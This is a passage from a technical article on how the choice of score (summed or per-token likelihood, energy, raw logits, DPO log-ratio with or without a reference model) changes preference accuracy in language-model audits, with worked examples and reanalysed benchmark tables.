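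The per-token average has no such distribution behind it, as *MARS* (2024), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, also notes. A toy model makes the reason plain. Let its vocabulary consist of two words and an end marker, and let each have probability 1/3 at every step. There are $2^{n-1}$ responses of $n$ tokens, counting the marker, and each has probability $3^{-n}$. Over all lengths, these probabilities sum to one:

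$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{2^{n-1}}{3^{n}}=1.$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities, however, is 1/3 for every response, whatever its length. Because there are infinitely many responses, these weights have an infinite total, and dividing by it cannot turn them into probabilities. Sampling in proportion to them would mean choosing uniformly from an infinite list, which is impossible.

Meng and colleagues nevertheless argue that the per-token average is closer to what guides generation, because beam search, which builds several candidate responses and keeps the best, commonly ranks its candidates this way. The argument holds for beam search, since any score can rank a finite list. The per-token average is also the usual choice for ranking the options of a multiple-choice question. But the argument doesn't carry over to ordinary sampling, which draws each token from the model's next-token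 probabilities and never computes an average over the response.

### How the tokenizer enters

Every model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same response can have 10 tokens for one model and 14 for another. Per-token log-likelihoods from two families are therefore in different units. If both models assign the response the same probability, with a total log-likelihood of −20, the first model's average is −2.0 per token and the second's is −1.43.

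Preference accuracy is less exposed to this problem, because it compares two responses under one model. The per-token score picks the chosen response when

$$\frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}<\frac{n^+}{n^-},$$

so the tokenizer matters only through the ratio of the two token counts. A tokenizer that needs 30% more tokens for every text leaves the accuracy unchanged. One that needs more tokens for only one of the responses, perhaps because it contains code or another language, can reverse the order. In the invented pair the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2, and the chosen response wins. If another tokenizer cut the rejected response into 14 tokens and left both totals unchanged, the right side would be 1.43 and the rejected response would win. A difference in per-token accuracy between two model families may thus partly reflect how they divide up the text. Dividing by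 the number of characters or bytes gives all models the same lengths, although the result is then a different score, with its own flip condition.

The summed score also depends on the tokenizer, though more subtly, because evaluators usually score only the tokenizer's standard way of splitting a text. The model gives some probability to other splits too, so the text's true probability is the sum over every token sequence that spells it. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) estimates this sum by sampling alternative sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the probabilities of the standard sequences can add up to less than one over all texts, with the typically small remainder on nonstandard sequences. Omitting a small share of each response's probability can change which response ranks higher only when their summed scores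 are close, whereas a change in token counts can reverse a per-token ranking even when the summed scores are 10 nats apart.

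## Energy scores and how they relate to likelihood

The idea of an energy score comes from statistical physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy. An energy-based model turns energies into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}e^{-E(x,y)}$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so the response with the lower energy is always more probable under this model. An evaluator can therefore use $-E$ as a score without knowing $Z(x)$.

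Papers on language models use "energy" for several quantities, including the negative log-likelihood, an energy computed from unnormalized outputs, and an energy produced by a separately trained network. These quantities can rank the same pair differently.

### Negative log-likelihood as an energy

Setting $E(x,y)=-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ turns any language model into an energy-based model with $Z(x)=1$. Li defines energy this way and also defines a per-token version that divides by length. Each energy score has the same preference accuracy as the matching likelihood score because the two differ only in sign.

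The per-token version doesn't really fit the formula above, because the weights $e^{-E}$ can sum to infinity, as in the three-token toy model. Li presents the energy view as an interpretation, and the definition of preference accuracy doesn't depend on it.

Calling a likelihood score an energy adds no information. Energies can still be useful for combining models, because adding two energies multiplies the unnormalized probabilities. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe many methods, including DPO, in terms of energy. They write a distribution as a base distribution multiplied by $e^{-E}$ and then normalized. If the base is the reference model, the negative energy of a DPO model is its implicit reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

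This makes the word "energy" ambiguous for a DPO model, because its likelihood and its reference ratio are both negative energies. In the invented pair with 20 and 10 tokens, the chosen response has an ordinary energy of 30 and the rejected one has 20, which favors the rejected response. Relative to the reference model, their energies are −6 and −4, which favors the chosen response, so a paper that reports accuracy "by energy" has to give the formula.

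### Eight Qwen models scored by per-token energy

Li measured accuracy by per-token energy on 5,120 RewardBench pairs. The eight models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Li also reported the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over all pairs. The main runs used a plain prompt, and a second set used Qwen's chat template.

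| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt (95% interval) | Margin | Accuracy, chat template | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B base | 61.5% (60.2–62.9) | 0.094 | 61.5% | 0.103 |
| 0.5B instruct | 62.5% (61.2–63.8) | 0.118 | 63.5% | 0.142 |
| 1.5B base | 66.5% (65.3–67.8) | 0.139 | 66.8% | 0.172 |
| 1.5B instruct | 67.2% (65.8–68.5) | 0.159 | 68.3% | 0.195 |
| 3B base | 69.3% (68.0–70.6) | 0.165 | 68.9% | 0.185 |
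| 3B instruct | 72.3% (71.1–73.5) | 0.267 | 77.2% | 0.501 |
| 7B base | 72.6% (71.4–73.8) | 0.201 | 73.2% | 0.218 |
| 7B instruct | 77.1% (75.9–78.2) | 0.350 | 77.8% | 0.689 |

Accuracy rises with size, and the instruction-tuned version beats the base version at every size. The intervals of the two versions overlap at 0.5B and 1.5B, so Li treats those comparisons with more caution. The paired formula is a better test. Assuming independent pairs, the 1.0-point gap at 0.5B would be significant if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 14% of pairs, and the 0.6-point gap at 1.5B would be significant if that share was below about 5%.

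A margin of 0.350 means that a typical token of the chosen response is about 1.4 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. The margin and the accuracy can rank models differently. With the plain prompt, the 3B instruct model and the 7B base model have almost the same accuracy, but the smaller model's margin is a third larger, and the intervals for the margins don't overlap. This doesn't show that the smaller model orders responses better, because doubling all of a model's log-likelihoods would double its margin without changing its accuracy.

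The mean margin is also harder to estimate. Li notes that a few rare tokens or very improbable responses can dominate it, and suggests clipping the margins or reporting their whole distribution. By Hoeffding's bound, if the margins lie in an interval of width 2, 738 pairs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For an interval of width 10, the bound requires about 18,400 pairs.

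With the chat template, instruction tuning still helps at every size. But the template raises the 3B instruct model's accuracy by 4.9 points, putting it clearly ahead of the 7B base model and almost level with the 7B instruct model. The apparent benefit of instruction tuning at 3B grows from 3.0 points to 8.3. For the 7B instruct model, the template nearly doubles the margin but raises accuracy by less than a point. Li computed no intervals for these runs. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of pairs were ties, which Li counts as misses.

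Accuracy was higher on code than on safety, so a benchmark with a different mix of pairs would have given different totals. The study covers one model family, one benchmark and one score, so we can't tell from it whether summed likelihood would rank the eight models in the same order.

### The raw logit and the free constant

The last layer of a language model outputs a number $z_t(v)$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which makes them probabilities. In logarithms,

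$$\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=z_t(y_t)-L_t,\qquad L_t=\log\sum_v e^{z_t(v)}$$

The raw-logit energy of a token is $-z_t(y_t)$. Averaging the raw logits over a response of $n$ tokens gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}z_t(y_t)=\frac1n\log\pi(y\mid x)+\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}L_t.$$

The raw-logit score is the length-normalized log-likelihood plus the average log-normalizer. The log-normalizer $L_t$ depends on the prompt and the earlier response tokens, but not on the next token. At the first token it is the same for both responses, so the two scores always rank one-token answers the same way. After that the contexts differ, so the log-normalizers can too.

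Raw-logit scores and per-token log-likelihoods rank two responses differently when the response with the lower log-likelihood has the higher average log-normalizer, and the difference in log-normalizers is larger than the difference in log-likelihoods. In the invented pair, the chosen response's log-likelihood is higher by 0.5 per token. If its average log-normalizer were 18 and the rejected response's were 19, their raw-logit scores would be 16.5 and 17, so the rejected response would score higher.

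This extra term is a problem because the model's predictions don't depend on it. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities but change the first token's energy from −2 to −12.

A real model's logits can also shift without changing its probabilities. Each logit is usually the product of a weight vector $w_v$ for the token and a vector $h_t$ that represents the context. Adding the same vector $a$ to every $w_v$ adds $a\cdot h_t$ to all the logits at position $t$. If the output weights are separate from the input embeddings, the altered model still assigns the same probability to every text, so its likelihood scores are unchanged. Its raw-logit accuracy may change, however, because $a\cdot h_t$ varies with the context.

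Ordinary training doesn't determine the constant. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) shows that, for models that choose from a list of options, adding the same amount to all energies for one input leaves the predictions, the usual losses and their gradients unchanged. The amount cancels when the model compares options because they all share one input. It doesn't cancel when a language model scores two responses token by token, because each prefix is a new input with its own undetermined constant, and the two responses have different prefixes.

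Summing the raw logits is worse than averaging them, because adding the same constant to every logit can change which response wins when the responses differ in length. In the example, the sums are 330 for the 20-token chosen response and 170 for the 10-token rejected one, so the chosen response now wins. Subtracting 20 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the sums −70 and −30, so the rejected response wins.

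In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom in image classifiers. They treated the logit for a label as the negative energy of the image and label together, so the log-normalizer is an unnormalized log-probability of the image. They then trained the network to make that probability high for real images. The trained network could generate images, and it classified 92.9% of a standard test set correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier.

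By analogy, $L_t$ in a language model would measure how typical the text so far is, but only if training had given it that meaning. Standard language models are not trained this way, but *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trains token-by-token models this way and reports improvements on two language tasks.

The terminology varies even more than this. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, uses "token-level energy" to mean $-L_t$, which does not depend on the observed token. A token's negative log-probability is its raw-logit energy minus this token-level energy.

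### Ranking scientific hypotheses with both energies

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* compares the two scores directly, using 1,323 scientific papers in 12 disciplines. Each paper had 16 candidate hypotheses, including the one it had actually pursued. Given a summary of earlier work and the research question, seven open-weight models scored each candidate separately by average negative log-likelihood and by average raw-logit energy. The researchers also gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, all 16 candidates at once and asked it for the best five.

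Over all seven models, the two energies look equivalent. The true hypothesis ranked first in 33.1% of cases by likelihood and 32.8% by raw logits, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The results for individual models are very different. Pairwise accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the true hypothesis ranked above one of the 15 others.

| Model | True hypothesis first, likelihood | Raw logit | Pairwise accuracy, likelihood | Raw logit |
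|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% | 68.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 32.7% | 24.6% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% | 70.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% | 73.2% | 45.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest pairwise accuracy of the seven models under likelihood and the highest under raw logits. Gemma 2 2B falls from second place to last. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.43, but seven models are too few to conclude that the scores tend to rank models in opposite ways. Llama 3.2 1B's success rates under the two scores differ by 21 percentage points, so its preferred hypothesis must differ between them on at least 21% of papers.

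The paper describes Phi-4, GPT OSS 20B and Gemma 4 12B as roughly comparable under the two scores, which is fair for GPT OSS, but the other two lose about eight points and their intervals don't come close to overlapping. The paper also calls Gemma 2 2B's 45.8% indistinguishable from chance. Even if we treat each paper's 15 comparisons as a single observation, the standard error can't exceed 1.4 points, so this accuracy is below chance. Yet the same model ranked the true hypothesis first twice as often as guessing would, so its raw logits must often have placed it near the bottom as well.

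One conjecture in the paper is that Gemma 2 gets worse because it passes its logits through a function that flattens large values. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 12B also gets worse and doesn't use the same flattening. The algebra above gives a more general explanation. The two scores differ only by the average log-normalizer, so that term must have helped the Llama models and hurt the Gemma models. Ranking the hypotheses by the log-normalizer alone would test this directly.

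The models also agree much less under raw logits. All seven rank the true hypothesis first for 167 papers under likelihood, but for only 3 under raw logits. If their successes were independent, we would expect less than one such paper under either score. Likelihood thus seems to reflect something the models share, though not necessarily scientific merit. The paper acknowledges that experts wrote the true hypotheses, which may be more fluent than the alternatives.

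The best result, 53.1%, was picked after the fact from 14 combinations of model and score, so choosing raw logits for a new model because of it would be risky. That choice would have lowered accuracy by eight points or more for three of the seven models.

GPT-5 put the true hypothesis first in 16.6% of cases, half the average for likelihood. Its reported pairwise accuracy is 37.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because GPT-5 named only five candidates and the calculation ranks the true hypothesis last whenever it isn't among them. Splitting ties among the unnamed candidates evenly raises the figure to about 57%, still well below the 69% to 74% for likelihood. The comparison used a single prompt and one model that is now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about prompted judges in general.

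### Energies trained to rank

Training can give raw logits the meaning they otherwise lack. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Energy-based Language Models with Different Architectures and Training Methods*, did this for speech recognition, where a language model helps choose among possible transcripts. One of their energies is the negative sum of the raw logits from a GPT-2 model. They trained it to distinguish real sentences from sentences another model generated. One version has a separate normalizer for each sentence length.

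Even with dedicated training, summed logits at best equalled likelihood across four tests. On a Mandarin test set, they gave a character error rate of 3.11%, the same as a fine-tuned GPT-2 scored by ordinary likelihood. They did slightly worse on the other three tests, for example 8.97% against 8.82% on a larger dataset. Other designs did a little better, including one built on a model that reads the sentence in both directions.

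Energies are more useful when they are trained to capture something that likelihood misses. For example, *Energy-Based Reranking* (Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues, 2020) drew 100 translations of each German sentence from a translation model and measured their quality by BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation. Choosing the most probable sample gave a BLEU score of 33.98, while choosing the sample with the highest BLEU gave 67.54. A real system could not make the second choice, because it requires the human translation, but the gap shows how much better some samples were than the most probable ones. For most sentences, the rankings by log-probability and BLEU were not strongly correlated.

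Their energy function is a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. It gives every token a number and averages them. Each training step takes two sampled translations of the same sentence, $y_h$ with the higher BLEU and $y_l$ with the lower, and reduces the loss

$$\max\left(0,\ \alpha\left[\mathrm{BLEU}(y_h)-\mathrm{BLEU}(y_l)\right]+E(x,y_h)-E(x,y_l)\right).$$

The loss is zero when the better translation's energy is lower by at least $\alpha$ times the difference in BLEU. The normalizer cancels, as it does in DPO.

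Choosing the sample with the lowest energy raised BLEU to 37.58, compared with 33.87 for the translation model's usual beam search. A version given only the English translation, without the German source, reached 35.68. About half of the gain therefore came from recognizing good English.

The choice of training pairs made a large difference. The English-only version fell from 35.68 to 33.75 when every pair included the human translation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that the translation model almost never produces the human translation exactly, so learning to recognize it doesn't help much in ranking the model's own samples.

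This energy function is effectively an explicit reward model. With $r=-E$, the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing $y^+$ is $\sigma(E(x,y^-)-E(x,y^+))$, and preference accuracy by $-E$ is ordinary reward accuracy. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies a small energy model of this kind to written-out reasoning. The accuracy of such a model measures how well it ranks responses, but does not show which responses are more probable under the language model that wrote them.

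Ranking responses also doesn't establish whether any of them is acceptable. Marín points out that four bad options can have the same energies as four good ones, apart from a constant that training does not determine. Likelihood energies have no free constant, but a good answer can still have an energy well above zero. If a prompt has 1,000 equally probable good answers, each has a probability of at most 1/1,000, and so an energy of at least 6.9 nats.

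Marín addresses this by adding an "empty answer" whose energy is always zero and training on some lists that contain no correct option. The resulting model ranked the correct option first in 43.8% of the test cases that had one, compared with 58.4% for Strands Decider 2B, a larger model. When no option was correct, Marín's model wrongly chose an option in 31.8% of cases, and the larger model did so in 39.3%. Preference accuracy would reflect only the larger model's advantage in ranking.

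## Released models scored in two ways on the same pairs

An audit can isolate the effect of the score by changing only the formula and keeping the model's weights and the preference pairs fixed. Three audits from 2024 allow this comparison. Chen and colleagues scored fourteen open-weight models by summed and by per-token likelihood. RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks for reward models, scored DPO models with and without a reference model. All of these models are at least two years old and far weaker than current ones, so their accuracies are historical measurements. They are useful for showing how much one model's accuracy changes with the formula.

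### Four tuned models and their ideal

All four tuned models that Chen and colleagues examined scored above 50% on AlpacaFarm by likelihood per token and well below 50% by summed likelihood. Zephyr's 54% and 42% are typical. The table also gives the accuracy of the ideal policy, which perfect training would produce. That accuracy depends on $\beta$, which is unknown for some models, so Chen and colleagues computed it for five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10, and the table shows the median.

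| Model | Per token | Ideal | Gap | Summed | Ideal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 44 | 42% | 99% | 57 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 44 | 42% | 99% | 57 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 44 | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 19 | 40% | 93% | 53 |

The last row probably contains the wrong model. Its accuracies (53.6% and 40.4%) match those that Chen and colleagues list elsewhere for Gemma-7B, Google's base model. For Gemma-7B-IT, the instruction-tuned version, they list 55.6% and 39.1%, a larger difference between the two scores.

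The ideal accuracies for the summed score look too high. A larger $\beta$ keeps the ideal policy closer to its reference model, so the lowest of the five values must be the one for $\beta=10$. At that setting even a unanimous vote moves the margin by only 0.7 nats. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly, yet the lowest ideal accuracy given for Zephyr is 90%. This would require the reference model to be wrong by less than 0.7 nats on almost half of all pairs. A single token can make that much difference, and errors over whole responses are usually many nats. The gaps of 53 to 59 points are therefore probably overstated. At the usual $\beta=0.1$ a unanimous vote moves the margin by 69 nats, so the ideal policy should still do much better than 42%, but the table doesn't reliably show how much better. The per-token ideals also tend to be overstated, because of the substitution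 used to compute them.

Chen and colleagues also scored the models from which Zephyr and Tülu 2 started their DPO training. Under both scores, DPO changed each model's accuracy by at most 1.4 points across six datasets, including UltraFeedback, on which both models had trained. For UltraFeedback, they counted a prompt as correct only if a model put all four responses in the right order, which guessing would achieve 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). Zephyr's accuracy there rose from 2.7% to 3.5% with per-token likelihood and from 1.5% to 1.8% with summed likelihood.

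Model rankings are less stable. On AlpacaFarm, Gemma-7B-IT is first of the fourteen by likelihood per token and last by summed likelihood. Its lead and its deficit are both only about one point, so neither place is secure, but evaluators who each looked at a different score would get opposite impressions of the model.

### Which way normalization moves accuracy

When the two likelihoods disagree, the per-token score is right if the chosen response is the longer one and wrong if it is the shorter one. Let $D_{\mathrm{long}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{short}}$ be the shares of all pairs on which each of these happens. Then

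$$A_{\mathrm{token}}-A_{\mathrm{sum}}=D_{\mathrm{long}}-D_{\mathrm{short}}.$$

The difference between a model's two accuracies sets a minimum for how many chosen responses are longer or shorter than the rejected ones. If normalization raises a model's accuracy by 20 points, the chosen response must be longer in at least 20% of the pairs.

The table shows the range over the fourteen models, from GPT-2 (2019) to 7-billion-parameter chat models. SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences set, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness data.

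| Dataset | Summed | Per token | Change from normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% | +3.3 to +7.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% | +9.4 to +16.5 |
| SHP, test | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% | +16.7 to +21.9 |
| SHP, training | 35.1–35.9% | 56.3–60.3% | +20.7 to +24.6 |
| GPT-J pairs | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% | −19.9 to +20.8 |

In the first four rows, every model gains accuracy, as we'd expect from data in which people tend to prefer longer responses. Scored per token, all fourteen models rank the SHP test pairs worse than chance and the SHP training pairs better than chance, so a paper's conclusion would depend on which part it used.

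GPT-2 and Gemma-7B have nearly the same accuracy on HH-RLHF with summed scores (46.0% and 46.5%), although Gemma is a much better language model. An obvious explanation is that the summed score depends mostly on which response is shorter. Always picking the shorter response would give the same accuracy for any model.

If Chen and colleagues had drawn a fresh sample of 1,000 pairs for every model, chance alone would have given the accuracies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, but the published accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3. This rough comparison implies that the models scored the same pairs and ranked nearly all of them the same way. If each model were equally likely to be right when two models disagree, a spread this small would mean that two typical models disagree on only about 2% of pairs.

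Dividing by length makes the standard deviation of the models' accuracies nearly three times as large on the same pairs. This supports the explanation that much of their agreement under summed scores comes from the length penalty, though some could arise because all language models assign higher probability to some phrases than to others. On SHP's training pairs, summed accuracies are likewise within 0.8 points of each other, while per-token accuracies are spread over 4 points.

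### The GPT-J pairs

The explanation holds only in part on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a set of machine-written answers on various subjects.

| Model | Summed | Per token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.9% | 81.5% | +15.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 69.5% | 90.3% | +20.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 76.9% | 93.1% | +16.2 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 76.5% | 56.6% | −19.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 79.6% | 95.1% | +15.5 |

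Summed accuracy rises by almost 14 points from GPT-2 to Zephyr. A pure preference for short responses could not produce this increase, so the larger models' probabilities also reflect something other than length.

The two Gemma models have almost the same accuracy with summed scores, but with per-token scores the instruction-tuned model's accuracy is 36.5 points lower than the other's. Normalization raises accuracy for thirteen of the fourteen models and lowers it for Gemma-7B-IT, so on this dataset whether it helps depends on the model as well as on the response lengths. The chosen response must be longer in at least roughly 21% of the pairs, because Pythia-2.8B gains 20.8 points from normalization, and shorter in at least roughly 20%, because Gemma-7B-IT loses 19.9.

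Suppose that the chosen response is shorter in about three quarters of the pairs, which is compatible with both limits. A model whose likelihood per token is almost unrelated to which answer is better would then score about 50% per token. Its summed likelihood would usually be higher for the shorter response, so it would score about 75% by that measure. Gemma-7B-IT's scores are close to both figures. If this explains them, the summed score hid a near-total failure to tell good answers from bad ones, because the better answer was usually the shorter one. Counting the pairs with a shorter chosen response would show whether it does.

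Gemma-7B-IT's figures need some caution. When Chen and colleagues added the AlpacaFarm pairs on which raters had tied, the model's summed accuracy fell from 39.1% to 34.1%, which suggests that about 13% of the pairs are ties. Adding that many ties could lower the per-token accuracy from 55.6% to about 48% at worst, but the published figure is 15.8%, so something else must have differed between the two calculations. The sharp drop on the GPT-J pairs might come from the prompt format, since a chat template alone changed the accuracy of one of Li's Qwen models by five points. A general effect of instruction tuning is less likely, because Llama-2-7B-Chat does about as well as its base model on these pairs under both scores.

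### Fourteen DPO models with and without a reference

Lambert and colleagues changed a different part of the formula, the reference term. They scored fourteen DPO models on RewardBench twice, first by the log-ratio to a reference model and then by the trained model's own likelihood. The averages below weight the benchmark's four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) equally. The last column counts the models that ranked lower with a reference and moved ahead without one.

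| Model, in order of accuracy with reference | With | Without | Rank without | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | 5 | 4 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | 7 | 5 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 78.6% | 65.6% | 2 | 1 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0% | 62.5% | 8 | 4 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1% | 61.3% | 11 | 6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | 4 | 2 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | 74.9% | 61.4% | 10 | 4 |
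| Matter-0.1-7B-DPO | 72.7% | 59.6% | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2% | 64.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 72.0% | 65.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4% | 62.4% | 9 | 0 |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr-1.6B | 70.2% | 60.2% | 12 | 0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 60.0% | 13 | 0 |

Every model loses accuracy without the reference, by 11.6 points on average, and the order changes a great deal. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rises from eleventh place to first. The last column adds up to 35, and fourteen models form 91 pairs, so 35 pairs of models swap places and 56 keep their order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is

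$$\tau=\frac{56-35}{91}\approx 0.23.$$

Two unrelated rankings of fourteen models would give a tau at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

Some of the swaps are between models with nearly equal averages and may be noise, since each average has a standard error of about one point. Noise can't explain the largest changes, such as Qwen1.5-7B-Chat moving from 10.9 points behind Mixtral with the reference to 2.6 points ahead without it. The order of the three Qwen sizes also reverses, with the smallest scoring best without the reference. But their averages with the reference are within a point of each other, so their order there is uncertain.

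The results by category trace the reversal to Chat. The table gives the average change when the reference is absent, in percentage points.

| Models | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | +30.5 | −29.9 | −28.4 | +2.1 |
| Eleven others | −8.8 | −18.3 | −28.3 | +3.6 |

If the Qwen models had lost 8.8 points on Chat like the others, their averages would have been just below 56%, and they would have taken the last three places. Pairs that include a Qwen model account for 23 of the 35 swaps. Among the other eleven models, 12 of 55 pairs swap, and tau is 0.56.

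Accuracy on the Reasoning category hardly depends on the reference model. Most of the category consists of correct and faulty versions of the same program, which often differ by only one or two tokens. The reference model gives the shared code nearly the same probability in both versions, so subtracting its log-likelihood mainly affects the few tokens that differ. The two versions are also almost equal in length, so the summed and per-token scores are unlikely to disagree.

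On Chat Hard, by contrast, all fourteen models do worse without a reference, by 10 to 31 points. Many of the rejected responses in this category are well-written answers to a slightly different question. Both the trained model and the reference model can assign such an answer a very high probability, in which case subtracting the reference model's score removes much of the answer's advantage.

### Which likelihood the reference-free score used

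"Without a reference" could mean the summed or the per-token likelihood. The discussion beside the table includes normalization as an option but does not specify which version produced the results. The category scores provide some evidence about which was used.

Lambert and colleagues give a Chat accuracy with the reference for eleven of the fourteen models. Adding the change from removing the reference puts these models' accuracy without it at about 81% to 89%. These figures are approximate because the averages in the paper's different tables differ by a few points. More than half of the 358 Chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with one from Alpaca 7B or OpenAI's older Davinci-003, which both typically wrote much shorter answers. A summed score would tend to pick the shorter answer and get most of those pairs wrong, which would make 81% very hard to reach.

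The Safety results support the same conclusion. The right response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs, and a refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer, so a summed score should get most of those 490 pairs right. But the same calculation gives Safety accuracies of only about 34% to 47% without a reference. A score that always preferred compliance would get 34%, because compliance is correct in the other 250 pairs. The comparison therefore very probably used likelihood per token, and we can infer little from its results about what summed likelihood would have given.

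Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that chosen responses would be about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. In the Chat subset that pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, the average lengths are close, at 1,790 and 1,774 characters. The pairs that include Alpaca and Davinci-003 are harder to reconcile with this design. Even when the averages match, the two responses in a pair can differ in length.

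### Whether the references were right

With a reference, the Qwen models had a Chat accuracy of only 54% to 62%, while most of the other models were above 90%. Without a reference, the Qwen models rose to about 87% to 89%, close to the rest. The low accuracy and the rise are equally odd.

A wrong reference is one possible cause. Lambert and colleagues list Mixtral and the Qwen chat models among the releases with an undocumented reference, so four of the fourteen results with a reference use a guessed one. Leaving out all four models removes the largest reversal and gives 10 swaps among 45 pairs. Tau is again 0.56, which means the two scores agree moderately well.

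The near-random accuracy that Lambert and colleagues found with a deliberately wrong reference is worse than the 60% to 67% without any reference. The reason is visible in the formula. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ be the incorrect reference. If each symbol stands for the probability that model gives the same response to the same prompt, then

$$\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}=\left(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)+\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\log\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}\right).$$

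The first term on the right is what training changed. The second is the difference between two language models that never saw the preference data, and it grows with response length. If the two models differ by 0.05 nats per token in a consistent direction, the second term is 10 nats for a 200-token response, which may be more than DPO moved the margin. Dropping the reference at least leaves a likelihood, which carries some information about quality.

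This explanation is incomplete for the Qwen models. They scored 85% to 90% on Reasoning and 66% to 70% on Chat Hard with the same references, among the best results of any DPO model. A wrong reference should have lowered those scores too, unless the two responses in each pair were so similar that most of the unwanted term canceled. Such similarity is plausible for code but not for most of Chat Hard.

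A reference can also come from the right family but the wrong stage of training. In the code repository for the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, the example commands for the two StableLM Zephyr models use the pretrained base model as the reference. If DPO began from an instruction-tuned model, as in the Zephyr recipe these models are named after, the ratio includes the effects of both instruction tuning and preference training. In that case, the score may be useful for ranking responses, but it is not the DPO reward.

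Tülu-2-DPO-7B appears in both audits, so we can compare its accuracy under three scores. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, it gets 46.1% by summed likelihood, 51.4% by per-token likelihood and 50.5% by the log-ratio. On SHP, it gets 23.4%, 45.3% and 45.6%. The samples differ because RewardBench uses SHP pairs with a larger difference in votes. Still, the model does not predict the SHP preferences under any of the three scores. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, gets 80.9% on RewardBench's SHP pairs.

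### A comparison that reverses on four training sets

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO models with explicit reward models as judges of responses. It uses pairs from Ai2's Tülu 2.5 series, with one model of each kind trained on each of four preference datasets, whereas most comparisons mix models trained on different data. It scores the DPO models both with and without their reference model, Tülu-2-13B.

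| Training data | DPO without reference | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

With the reference, the DPO model wins on all four datasets by 2.0 to 5.3 points, but without it the model loses on all four by 3.3 to 9.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have more potential as reward models, though an evaluator with the same models and no reference would have concluded the opposite.

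The score here should include the reference model, because Liu and colleagues used the DPO models as reward models. Scores without the reference model give likelihood accuracy, which is below 50% on Nectar and Chatbot Arena, even though the same models' reward accuracy is 58% to 59%.

The reward formula subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, which cancels much of what made a response likely before preference training. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the reference model improves the reward by scaling it.

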